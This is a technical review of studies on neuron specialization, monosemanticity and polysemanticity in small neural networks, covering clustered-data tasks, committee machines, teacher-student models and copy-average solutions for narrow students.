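Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialized if S_j is at least 0.9, meaning that at least 81% of the squared length of its weight vector lies in one cluster's plane. Both weight vectors of a gated neuron must reach 0.9 for the same cluster. The share of variance can differ from this share of squared weight, because the numbers that reveal the cluster vary much less than the others.

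The monosemanticity score M_j measures firing. If c is the cluster to which neuron j is specialized, then

M_j = (activation energy within cluster c) / (sum of the activation energies within all clusters)

A neuron that fires evenly on 25 clusters scores 0.04. A score above 0.5 means most of the neuron's activation energy comes from its own cluster. Biases affect M_j but not S_j.

A neuron with a perfect S_j can have almost any M_j. The weights of the four ReLU neurons below lie entirely in one cluster's plane, so S_j is 1 for each. Their M_j values follow from the distribution of the inputs.

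| Weight on the cluster's mean | Weight on its predictive direction | Bias | S_j | M_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first neuron favors its own cluster, but it also fires on about half of the inputs from each of the other 24, because its predictive number varies just as much there. The second fires less on its own cluster than on any other. S_j does not show this because squaring the dot products removes their signs. Only the fourth neuron has enough weight on the cluster's mean and a low enough bias to stay mostly silent on other clusters.

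### How many neurons have both properties

The next table gives averages over three training runs. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is approximately the share of active neurons that are both specialized and monosemantic.

| Task | Neurons | Active, out of 4,096 | Specialized (% of active) | M_j above 0.5 (% of specialized) | Both (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
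| 25 clusters, perpendicular directions | ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 10.3 |
| | GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 35.5 |
| | ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 42.3 |
| | SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41.4 |
| 50 clusters, non-perpendicular directions | ReLU | 3,332 | 22.2 | 99.5 | 22.1 |
| | GELU | 502 | 74.6 | 65.4 | 48.8 |
| | ReGLU | 399 | 75.3 | 99.2 | 74.7 |
| | SwiGLU | 692 | 39.9 | 68.9 | 27.5 |

In the first task, active GELU neurons specialize about five times as often as active ReLU neurons, but fewer than half of the specialized GELU neurons are monosemantic. Using weight alignment as a stand-in for monosemanticity would rank GELU first of the four networks, but it ranks third by the share of active neurons that are both specialized and monosemantic. The ranking also changes if neurons are counted instead. The ReLU network has about 400 neurons with both properties and the GELU network about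 150, but ReLU's share is smaller because it has nine times as many active neurons.

Chance does not explain the specialization. Abedsoltan and colleagues gave each active neuron random weight directions without changing its total weight on the cluster-revealing numbers or on the predictive numbers. They repeated this 5,000 times for each trained network. On average, at most 0.000025% of the randomized neurons reached a score of 0.9.

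The evidence on selective firing is weaker, because the paper calculated M_j only for specialized neurons. An active neuron that falls short of 0.9 might also fire mainly on one cluster, so the last column could underestimate how many are monosemantic. More importantly, without scores for the other neurons, we cannot tell whether specialized neurons are more selective than the rest. The paper calls the two properties "closely associated", but its tables show only that many neurons have both.

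In the second task, the directions overlap. Only 20 numbers reveal the cluster and 20 determine the label, so the 50 cluster means can't all be perpendicular to each other, and neither can the 50 predictive directions. Neurons still specialize, and nearly all specialized ReLU neurons are monosemantic. The overlap could have made neurons more selective, but so could other differences between the tasks. The second task has twice as many clusters, no irrelevant inputs and less noise in the numbers that reveal the cluster. The ReLU networks also trained with a higher learning rate, which led to more monosemantic neurons in the experiments by Jermyn and colleagues.

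In a third task, where each label depends on three directions instead of one, 95% of active ReGLU neurons specialized, and all of those were monosemantic. SwiGLU networks had the lowest test error in both tasks in the table, although ReGLU networks had a larger share of neurons that were both specialized and monosemantic.

### Why a neuron settles on one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that neurons specialize in a simplified version of the task. In this version, all means and predictive directions are perpendicular and have length one. Inputs within a cluster vary equally in every direction, so the clusters overlap heavily. In every cluster, the label is (t³ − 3t)/√6, where t is the cluster's predictive number. The network has ReLU neurons without biases and trains by gradient descent with very small steps and unlimited data. The hidden weights start out tiny and random, and the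 output weights start at zero.

At first the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each changes direction so as to strengthen the correlation, positive or negative, between its own activation and the label. If b_c is the dot product of the neuron's direction with the mean of cluster c, and ρ_c its dot product with the predictive direction, this correlation is proportional to

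b₁ρ₁³ exp(−b₁²/2) + b₂ρ₂³ exp(−b₂²/2) + … + b_Kρ_K³ exp(−b_K²/2)

where K is now the number of clusters. Because each ρ_c is cubed, concentrating on one cluster pays off. A neuron that balances between two clusters is in an unstable position, since a small shift toward either one strengthens the correlation. Almost every random starting direction therefore leads to a single cluster's plane. Theorem 1 states that, for any tolerance δ, there is a time early in training when every neuron has a specialization score of at least √(1 − δ²), provided the initial weights are small enough. For δ = 0.1, that is 0.995.

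Chance decides which cluster a neuron settles on, and all clusters are equally likely. For every cluster to get at least one neuron with probability 1 − η, it is enough that the number of neurons m satisfies

m ≥ K log(K/η)

With 25 clusters and η = 0.01, this comes to 25 × ln 2,500, or 196 neurons. With only 25 neurons, an average of nine clusters would have no neuron, because each neuron matches a cluster independently of the others and many match the same one.

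Theorem 1 covers only specialization, but its proof shows how much specialization and monosemanticity can differ. In the proof, neurons approach directions with about 21% of their squared length along their cluster's mean and 79% along its predictive direction. The theorem counts all of these neurons as almost perfectly specialized, but by symmetry half of them point toward the mean and half point away from it. A neuron that points toward the mean fires on 68% of the inputs from its own cluster and 50% of those from any other, which gives an M_j of 0.076 for 25 clusters. A neuron that points away from the mean fires on only 32% of the inputs from its own cluster, and its M_j is 0.019, less than half the score of a neuron that fires equally on every cluster.

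Theorem 2 concerns the benefit of specialization. As the number of clusters K grows, a ReLU network with a limit on the size of its weights can learn the task from about K⁷ examples. Kernel methods cannot learn it from any number of examples that grows as a fixed power of K, even when they receive the best single set of directions for the whole dataset. (The network in this theorem is the best fit to the data, which gradient descent might not find.)

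The proof builds a suitable network mostly from pairs of specialized neurons with opposite output weights. On inputs from any other cluster, the two neurons in a pair have equal activations, so their contributions to the output cancel. Each neuron still fires on about half of those inputs, so only the pair's combined output is specific to one cluster. The advantage in Theorem 2 therefore comes from the alignment of the weights and does not require monosemantic neurons.

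### What clustered data can show about committee machines

The study supports the comparison by showing that specialization still occurs without several of the committee machine's usual assumptions. The networks had biases and trainable output weights, the inputs did not come from a single Gaussian distribution, and in the second task the directions were not perpendicular.

The mechanism also has a counterpart in committee machines. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, the student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. After that, a student unit's overlap with a teacher unit grows at a rate proportional to a power of that overlap, so the largest overlap grows fastest. The power is two if g has a cubic part. In Theorem 1, the cubed ρ_c likewise leads to growth at a rate proportional to ρ_c². The cubic label has no linear or quadratic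 part, which may be why the neurons can specialize from the start.

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks on between 20,000 and 500,000 examples to compare their errors, but they report specialization scores only for those trained on 500,000. Their results therefore do not show whether specialization begins at a threshold amount of data, as it does in the committee machine.

The networks also had many more neurons than clusters, with 164 per cluster in the first task and 82 in the second, so no neuron had to serve two clusters for lack of space. Each input belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas a sentence can involve many features at once. The tasks therefore avoid two conditions that make superposition difficult to interpret.

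Ordinary networks do not always specialize, even when each input belongs to only one cluster. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) study a related task in which each label also contains a function shared by all clusters. The strength and sign of this function differ between clusters so that its contributions cancel overall, and different clusters change the weights in conflicting directions. Kawata and colleagues prove that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters, while a network with a built-in router, which sends each input to suitable subnetworks, succeeds.

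*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite of monosemantic neurons. Its ReLU networks received an object and one of several contexts, and had to list the object's properties, some of which applied only in that context. No neuron became specific to one context. Some neurons were active in every context and the rest in all but one, both with three contexts and with five. This arrangement emerged because it learns fastest, as a neuron that is active in more contexts has more examples to learn from.

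## Networks with neurons to spare

The networks trained on clustered data had plenty of neurons for every cluster, yet many of their specialized neurons got most of their activation from clusters other than the one they specialized in. This suggests that a shortage of neurons is not the only cause of polysemanticity. If it were, a network with enough neurons would have one feature per neuron, and experiments with both committee machines and superposition models contradict this.

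### What a wide student can do with its extra units

Suppose that a student has more hidden units than its teacher and that training also adjusts its output weights a₁, a₂ and so on. The student then computes

a₁g(J₁·x) + a₂g(J₂·x) + … + a_K g(J_K·x)

A student network with more hidden units than its teacher can reproduce the teacher exactly by copying each teacher unit once and giving the spare units output weights of zero. Several student units can also copy the same teacher unit, as long as their output weights add up to the teacher unit's output weight. A group of spare units can also share one input weight vector and have output weights that sum to zero.

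*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves that for certain smooth activation functions there are no other exact solutions if the inputs cover the whole input space. For a teacher with three units and a student with four, the solutions form 60 families. In 24 families one student unit is spare, and in the other 36 two student units copy the same teacher unit. Şimşek and colleagues also trained 50 students with ten units each on a teacher with four. All 50 matched the teacher almost perfectly, and each of the 500 hidden units either copied a teacher unit or cancelled out.

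The theorem allows some mixed units. A unit that cancels out can have any weight vector, so it may respond to several features even though it has no effect on the output.

The theorem also excludes ReLU. A ReLU unit can be split into copies with shorter weight vectors, since ReLU(u) = ReLU(0.6u) + ReLU(0.4u), even when all output weights are fixed at one, as in a committee machine. But a committee machine that matches its teacher exactly still can't contain mixed units. A mixed unit would put a corner in the student's output where the teacher's output has none, and no other unit could remove it, because all the output weights are positive. If some output weights can be negative, mixed units become useful, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so a pair of them can supply part of a linear function.

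### Sigmoidal and ReLU students in 2019

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues examined which of these solutions training finds. They used online learning with a little noise in the teacher's labels. In one experiment, the teacher had two units, the student had five, and all output weights were fixed at one. With erf units, two student units matched the two teacher units and the other three matched neither. With ReLU units, all five student units kept some overlap with a teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues attributed this to how easily a sum of ReLU units can be rewritten with a different number of them.

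The three spare erf units were not quite silent, because their weights picked up the noise in the labels. For a small learning rate η and noise variance σ², the error that remains after training is about

(σ²η/2π) · (L + M/√3)

where L is the number of spare units and M the number of teacher units. With three spare units and two teacher units, the spare units cause 72% of this error.

When the output weights were trained too, an erf student used all five of its units. Two copied one teacher unit and three copied the other, and the output weights in each group summed to roughly that teacher unit's output weight. The student in effect averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher unit, so extra units now lowered the error. Training the output weights instead of fixing them was therefore enough to make the extra units in this kind of student copy teacher units rather than go silent.

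The ReLU students did not show this pattern of copies. The experiments suggested that sigmoidal students specialize and ReLU students do not.

### How the starting weights reverse both results

Jarvis and colleagues found two exceptions to this rule in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*. By choosing the starting weights of both layers, they trained a ReLU student that specialized and a sigmoidal student that did not.

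To find out which property of the starting weights matters, they used a teacher with one unit and a student with two. They used an entropy to measure how evenly the student units shared the work. It is zero when one unit does everything and about 0.69 when both do the same amount. For both ReLU and sigmoidal units, the overall size of the starting weights made a difference, but the strongest influence was how unequal the two output weights were at the start.

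Their explanation comes from an even simpler network, with two hidden units and g(u) = u. Each unit forms a pathway from the input to the output, with an input weight vector w and an output weight h, and contributes h(w·x). Let the vector e stand for what the network still has to learn about the relation between input and output. With very small steps and suitable units of time, gradient descent changes the weights of each pathway at the rates

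dw/dt = h e

dh/dt = w·e

Both h² and |w|² therefore change at the rate 2h(w·e), and their difference

λ = h² − |w|²

stays constant throughout training. Jarvis and colleagues call λ the imbalance of the pathway. They consider only positive imbalances, where the output weight is larger than the input weights.

They also assume that w lines up with the target direction early in training. From then on, a single number ω, the product of h and the length of w, describes how much the pathway contributes. For inputs with uncorrelated components of variance one, the first pathway's contribution grows at the rate

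dω₁/dt = √(λ₁² + 4ω₁²) · (s − ω₁ − ω₂)

where s is the total that the two pathways have to learn. The second pathway follows the same equation with its own λ and ω. At the start, when both contributions are close to zero, the growth rate is about λs, so the pathway with the larger imbalance gets ahead. As it grows, the last factor shrinks and the other pathway slows down. Jarvis and colleagues treat this as a race. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one has begun to learn, one unit ends up doing all the work and the network has specialized. They calculated the outcome for many pairs of imbalances and found that specialization sets in as the faster pathway's imbalance increases. Increasing the slower pathway's imbalance can prevent it.

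They describe the change as a clear phase transition, but it is gradual in their equations. If both pathways start with input weights close to zero, the ratio ω₁/ω₂ equals λ₁/λ₂ at every moment. Imbalances of 2 and 1 lead to a final split of 67% to 33%, and imbalances of 19 and 1 lead to a split of 95% to 5%. Where the boundary falls depends on how small a pathway's contribution must be to count as not having begun.

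This network has only one direction to learn, so both units respond to the same feature, whichever unit takes it over. Specialization as Jarvis and colleagues define it, with one unit taking over a feature, therefore does not show whether a unit fires selectively. The table applies the different definitions to a wide student, counting the direction each teacher unit reads as one feature.

| Outcome | Does each active unit overlap mainly with one teacher unit? | Specialized according to Jarvis and colleagues? | One feature per active unit? |
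|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each teacher unit, silent spares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several copies of each teacher unit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Units that mix teacher units | No | No | No |

With a single teacher unit, an unspecialized student can only belong in the second row. The experiments with one teacher unit therefore show that the starting weights influence how many units share a feature. Monosemanticity depends instead on how many features share a unit.

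Another experiment by Jarvis and colleagues comes closer to it. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden ReLU neurons to reproduce a 16-number summary of images of handwritten digits. When the output weights started larger than the input weights, the average neuron fired on fewer of the 60,000 images. Adding an explicit penalty on activity removed the effect of the starting weights. But the experiment measured only how often neurons fired, and a neuron that fires rarely can still respond to several unrelated things.

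### Teacher units that no student unit matches

The initial weights also affect whether every teacher unit is matched by a student unit. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied ReLU students with trainable output weights, mostly with the same number of units as the teacher. In an idealized analysis of two units, some starting directions led both student units to the same teacher unit and left the other unmatched. This happened only when the teacher's output weights had opposite signs, so it doesn't happen in a standard committee machine, whose output weights share a sign. But with finite data and ordinary training, students often failed even when the signs were equal, apparently because units drifted until they were always on or always off for the training inputs.

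Sandbrink and colleagues then calculated the total overlap between student and teacher before training, using the best pairing of units and taking the output weights into account. This overlap predicted better than chance whether a student would match its teacher, but it was no better than chance at predicting failures in which every unit still switched on for some inputs and off for others. The starting overlap is therefore only part of the explanation.

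Students with spare units fail less often to learn all of the teacher's features. In the 2021 work by Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, students with five units matched a four-unit teacher from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 units did so consistently. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) gives one reason. It proves that, for ReLU students, splitting a suitable unit into two that point in the same direction and sum to the original turns a local optimum into a point from which training can continue downhill. However, extra units also give the student more ways to distribute the teacher's features among them.

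### Several features on one neuron by chance

In superposition models, features sometimes share a neuron even when there are neurons to spare. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because the network could reach a low loss without it. A forum post by the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it arises.

The post uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without the offsets, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), and gives it at least as many hidden neurons m as features n. Every training input has exactly one active feature, with the value 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty equal to a constant c times the sum of the neurons' absolute activations. A feature stored on one neuron with weight 1 adds c to the loss, while a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons in a vector of the same length adds 10c. The penalty thus creates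 a privileged basis, which the basic toy model lacks.

Training changes the weights between a feature and the neurons in two main ways. Up to a constant factor, learning to reproduce the feature makes each weight grow at the rate

(1 − squared length of the feature's column in W) × (size of the weight)

The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate c, whatever its size, so weights above a threshold grow and the rest shrink. Once the column's length has settled close to one, the threshold is about 1.25 standard deviations of the random weights, so roughly a fifth of them grow. As small weights disappear, the threshold rises until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the strongest connection to it at the start.

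Each feature goes through this winner-take-all process almost independently, so the same neuron can win for two features. If the two features' weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of the weights soon drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, either feature alone would produce a negative signal at the other's output, which the ReLU removes, so the two features can share the neuron without interfering.

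It is easy to estimate how often this happens. Two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions involve opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

n²/(4m)

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons. A network with 1,024 neurons would have about 16, and one with 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, would still have about four. The number falls below one only when the network has more than roughly 16,000 neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons that agree with the formula.

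One commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features that share a neuron are both active, their contributions to the neuron cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The training data contain no such inputs, so training doesn't discourage the sharing. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature were active independently and often enough. The authors agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together, and expected the winner-take-all process to dominate in most cases. Neither had tested this by varying how often features coincide. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incidental interference" only for features that rarely or never occur together.

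The way features share a neuron is also specific to this model. Its hidden neurons have no activation function, so a neuron can be positive for one feature and negative for another, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. The post suggests that other networks might use context to distinguish two features that share a neuron, and it acknowledges that L1 penalties are uncommon in practice. Shi and colleagues add that noise can also preserve sharing that arose by chance. They note that establishing superposition instead would require showing that more features can be recovered from the layer than it has neurons.

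If a neuron is polysemantic by chance, changing the course of training might fix it. The post proposes duplicating the neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. Each feature might then settle on a different copy. But the winner-take-all process would assign each feature to one of the copies at random, so this should separate the features only about half the time.

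### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks without an L1 penalty, and on average eight of the 512 features were active at once. The networks had to recover the features from 64 numbers, using 1,024 ReLU neurons, or two per feature. Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature separately and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature supplied more than 99.9% of its total response.

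The learning rate affected which of several equally good solutions a network reached. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that narrowly missed the cutoff. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that the solutions are separate local optima, because the number of monosemantic neurons hardly changed once the loss had leveled off.

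The starting biases could also determine which of these solutions the network reached. Lowering all biases by 1 at the start silenced the neurons, and the biases then decayed toward zero until the neurons began to fire. With this start, every learning rate led to a highly monosemantic network, and the loss was slightly lower than before.

Some polysemantic neurons remained even in networks with neurons to spare. Each of these networks had 64 inputs and 65 polysemantic neurons with positive biases. With 32 inputs there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130. Together they computed a linear correction to the output. These neurons seem to be useful, so their number depends on the size of the input, not on a shortage of neurons.

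In a second task, where the networks computed the absolute values of the features, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. A negative starting bias was no longer enough to produce them, and training also required a high learning rate or slower bias decay.

These experiments show that polysemantic neurons can persist when features occur together and neurons are plentiful, but do not settle the dispute about chance collisions. As Jermyn and colleagues made the features more common, the networks gradually became more polysemantic, the opposite of what the commenter had predicted for the other model. A likely reason is that the 64 input numbers are too few to recover so many active features exactly. When the average input had about twice as many active features as numbers, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

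### Why the spare neurons end up differently

In both committee machines and superposition models, having enough neurons makes one feature per neuron possible but does not ensure it. Training can enlarge small differences in the starting weights until they determine what a neuron represents. In a committee machine with dense inputs, a unit that mixes two teacher units causes errors on nearly every example, so training constantly favors separating them, and the spare units of a successful student tend to become silent or duplicate others. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, two features that share a neuron never occur together, so sharing causes no error that would lead training to separate them. The committee machine can therefore explain why the starting weights matter in a wide network, but its usual inputs are too dense for features that share a neuron by chance to keep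 sharing it.

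## Too few neurons and dense inputs

A student with fewer neurons than its teacher cannot copy every teacher unit, so it has to leave some features out or let several share a neuron. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues mostly dropped features when they were dense. A narrow committee machine also receives dense inputs, but it usually does something other than copy as many teacher units as it can and ignore the rest.

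### Copying and averaging

In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, by Şimşek and colleagues, the teacher has k units with perpendicular weight vectors of length one and output weights of one. The student has n neurons, fewer than k, and training adjusts its output weights too. The error is the average squared difference between their outputs, without the factor ½ used earlier.

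They begin with a student that has a single neuron. For erf, ReLU and several other functions, they prove that the best neuron points equally toward all k teacher vectors, so that its overlap with each is 1/√k. For erf, its weight vector has length 1/√(2k − 1), its output weight is k, and the remaining error is

L(k) = k/3 − (2/π)·k²·arcsin(1/(2k))

(The proof that no other length works as well relies partly on numerical integration.) This neuron computes the same function as the whole student on Saad and Solla's plateau.

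With more neurons, the student can divide the teacher's units into groups and assign one neuron to each group. A neuron copies the teacher unit if its group has only one, and otherwise averages the units in the group. Şimşek and colleagues call this a copy-average configuration. Because erf is odd, neurons with perpendicular weight vectors have uncorrelated activations, so the groups don't affect one another and their errors add up.

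Take a teacher with eight units and a student with three neurons. Each erf unit has a variance of 1/3, so the teacher's output has a variance of about 2.67. If two neurons copy and the third averages the other six units, the error is

L(6) = 2 − (2/π)·36·arcsin(1/12) ≈ 2 − 1.912 = 0.088

The formula gives the following errors for every way to divide the eight units, and for a student that copies three of them exactly and ignores the rest.

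| Sizes of the three groups | Error |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 6 | 0.088 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.096 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.097 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 0.103 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 0.104 |
| 1, 1, 1, with five units ignored | 1.667 |

The most uneven division gives the lowest error because each unit added to a neuron's average raises the error by less than the one before. Adding a second unit to a neuron that copies one raises the error by 0.023, while adding a sixth to a neuron that averages five raises it by only 0.015. Moving units from small groups to the largest one therefore lowers the error until every other neuron has just one unit.

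### Why one neuron can stand in for six

For Gaussian inputs, any function g(u) is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear remainder that is uncorrelated with u. An erf unit is nearly linear over most of the values it receives. Its linear part has variance 1/π, about 95% of the unit's total variance.

The linear parts of six units add up to a single linear function, which the averaging neuron can reproduce almost perfectly. Its weight vector has a length of only 0.30, which keeps its input in the range where erf is nearly linear, and its output weight of 6 restores the scale. It misses essentially only the six units' nonlinear parts, each with a variance of about 0.015.

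Copying a teacher unit also recovers the nonlinear part of its output, but this reduces the error only slightly. One neuron that averages all eight units leaves an error of 0.119, and the two copying neurons reduce it only to 0.088. Each copy therefore explains about 0.6% more of the teacher's variance, so in this model there is little pressure for a neuron to match a single feature.

The averaging neuron also depends on the trainable output weights. In a standard soft committee machine, these weights are fixed at one and an erf neuron's output never exceeds one in magnitude, so no single neuron could replace six. A narrow student with fixed output weights might need several neurons to replace them.

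### What is proved and what training finds

Şimşek and colleagues prove that every copy-average configuration of erf neurons is a critical point, where the error has zero slope. They also prove that the best configuration in this family has n − 1 copies and one average. Neither result excludes a better solution outside the family. They conjecture that none exists when n/k is small enough, in which case the lowest possible error would be L(k − n + 1).

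In simulations of gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the exact average error, the outcome of training depended on n/k for students with 8, 12 and 16 neurons. The simulations used 20 random starts for each pair of n and k.

| n/k | Where training ended | Which solution has the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | Always n − 1 copies and one average | Copy-average |
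| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Either solution, depending on the start | Copy-average |
| About 0.6 to 0.75 | Always perturbed copies | Copy-average |
| Above about 0.75 | Always perturbed copies | Perturbed copies |

In the third range, all 20 runs missed a solution known to be better. Training therefore does not always find the best use of too few neurons, even with unlimited data.

When the student was much narrower than the teacher, its neurons first approached the single-neuron average together. Then n − 1 of the n neurons each came to match a different teacher unit. The last neuron's overlaps with the copied units became negative, then faded to zero. This resembles specialization in a student of full width, except that one neuron stays on the plateau permanently. A student with 8 neurons and a teacher with 64 units ends up with seven copies and one neuron that averages the other 57 units. Under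 these conditions, a severe shortage of neurons produces one very mixed neuron rather than a layer of slightly mixed ones.

In the "perturbed copies" solution, each student neuron approximately matches a different teacher unit. With eight neurons and nine teacher units, exact copies would leave an error of 0.333, and the copy-average solution leaves 0.023. The perturbed copies leave an even smaller error, so their deviations from exact copies must reproduce nearly all of the ninth unit's linear part.

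The eight neurons could represent the ninth teacher unit by each leaning slightly toward it. If we add one eighth of the ninth teacher vector to each of the eight copied vectors, the Gaussian formulas give an error of 0.021. Each neuron then has an overlap of 0.99 with its own teacher unit and 0.12 with the ninth. Someone who inspected these neurons one at a time would consider all of them specialized and find none for the ninth feature, although the output includes it. Leaning produces more error when a few neurons have to represent many extra features. The same estimate for other sizes puts the crossover near n/k = 0.8, fairly close to the observed 0.75.

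### ReLU neurons

ReLU is not an odd function, so even neurons with perpendicular weight vectors have correlated effects on the output, and copy-average configurations are generally not critical points. Şimşek and colleagues studied narrow ReLU students with several neurons only in simulations. Some runs failed to converge, and the paper describes the best solutions from the runs that did.

The ReLU solutions look similar to the erf ones. Four ReLU neurons made perturbed copies when the teacher had 5 units, and came close to three copies and one averaging neuron when it had 8 or 16. Twelve neurons made perturbed copies when the teacher had 16 or 24 units and switched to averaging at 32. The averaging neuron kept a negative overlap with the copied units. Unlike in the erf experiments, n/k alone did not determine the outcome, since at a ratio of one half four neurons used averaging while twelve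 still made perturbed copies.

A ReLU neuron is also much worse than an erf neuron at averaging several units. When a single ReLU neuron approximates the sum of six ReLU units, its lowest error is 2.34, or 30% of the mean squared output of 7.77. The corresponding figure for erf is about 4%. A ReLU neuron without a bias always combines equal linear and absolute-value parts, but the sum of six units needs a different mixture.

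*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to study networks with a trainable linear connection straight from input to output. This connection can supply the whole linear part, leaving only the absolute-value parts for the neurons. The paper's main theorem concerns students at least as wide as the teacher, but the idea also matters for narrower ones. With a linear connection, the three erf neurons in the earlier example could copy three units while the connection supplied the linear part of the other five. The error would be about 0.075, lower than the 0.088 with an averaging neuron. Many modern networks have some kind of skip connection, so the averaging neuron may partly result from leaving them out.

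Near n/k = 1, a ReLU student can also fail to copy the teacher's units for reasons unrelated to a shortage of neurons. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) tracked the overlaps of 17-unit students learning from 17-unit teachers, from 10,000 random starts. Many students got stuck in local optima where some of their units pointed away from the corresponding teacher units and the others compensated. This became rare when students had two extra units.

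### One summed output or separate outputs

The averaging neuron responds to six features, which makes it polysemantic if we count the direction of each teacher unit as a feature. But the student's output doesn't need to show how much each of the six contributed, because the teacher's output is their sum.

Suppose we keep the same three neurons but ask for eight outputs, one for each teacher unit, where every output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The best estimate of any one of the six averaged units is the averaging neuron's activation with a weight of one, which captures only 16% of that unit's variance. The neuron overestimates some units whenever it underestimates others, so the errors almost cancel when we add the six estimates together, but each error counts in full when the outputs are separate.

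| Three neurons, eight teacher units | Error with one summed output | Total error with eight separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies and one average of six | 0.088 | 1.68 |
| Three copies, five units ignored | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Averaging is about 19 times better than ignoring five units when the output is a sum. It is slightly worse when the outputs are separate, which agrees with the dense toy model. The difference between a narrow committee machine and a superposition model with dense inputs therefore comes largely from whether the network must output a sum or separate values.

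The averaging neuron is also not an example of superposition. The three weight vectors in the best copy-average configuration are perpendicular, so the student uses three directions in three dimensions. All six averaged features increase the neuron's input by the same amount, so a later layer could not distinguish them, even if only one were active. One could even call the neuron monosemantic for a broader feature, the sum of the six.

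A summed output doesn't make every kind of mixing harmless. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study a narrow network whose target is one number, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where v_i is the importance of feature i. The neurons square their inputs. A neuron that reads x₁ + x₂ therefore outputs x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, and the last term is not in the target. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the average error is

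(κ − 1)·Σ(|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2·Σ(W_i·W_j)²

where W_i holds the weights from feature i to the neurons, the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features, and κ is the average of x_i⁴. The first term measures how well the network represents each feature's contribution, and the second is the cost of mixing.

For Gaussian inputs, κ is 3. When κ is 3 or less, the best network with n neurons fully represents the n most important features and ignores the rest. Features share dimensions only when κ is higher, as it is for sparse features. So with quadratic neurons and dense inputs, even a network with a single output drops features instead of averaging them. Averaging requires both a summed output and an activation function with a large linear part.

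### Strong and weak teacher units

The shape of the activation function determines how much a neuron gains by averaging. Suppose that g is a single Hermite polynomial of degree p. A neuron that averages ℓ perpendicular, equally strong teacher units has an overlap of 1/√ℓ with each, and can account for as much variance as

ℓ^(2 − p)

teacher units provide. A neuron that copies one unit accounts for one. When p is 1, averaging captures the variance of all ℓ units. When p is 2, it is exactly as good as copying, and from p = 3 onward it is worse.

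Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, prove a matching result about training. If g has no linear or quadratic part and the teacher vectors are perpendicular, each student neuron turns toward the nearest teacher vector. The training objective rewards only correlation with the teacher's output, so the neurons do not interact, and their number does not affect where each one goes. But if every pair of teacher vectors has the same positive overlap, the average of all the teacher vectors becomes a stable solution once that overlap exceeds c/(c + k), where c is a constant and k is the number of teacher units. This threshold falls as k grows. Models with perpendicular features may therefore overstate how naturally copying arises in networks whose features overlap.

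In the copy-average results so far, all the teacher units had equal output weights, so none was more useful than another for a narrow student to learn. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) lets the teacher's output weights differ widely. The activation function is even and has no quadratic part, and each student neuron's output weight equals the squared length of its weight vector. The student trains on a stream of new Gaussian examples.

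The student network provably learns the teacher's units one at a time, roughly from the strongest to the weakest. A student neuron makes almost no progress for a long time and then quickly aligns with a teacher unit. If two teacher units have equally good starting overlaps, the one with twice the output weight takes half as long to learn. A weaker unit can still be learned first if its starting overlap happens to be large enough. Once a neuron has matched a unit, that unit no longer contributes to the error, and the remaining neurons can move toward other units.

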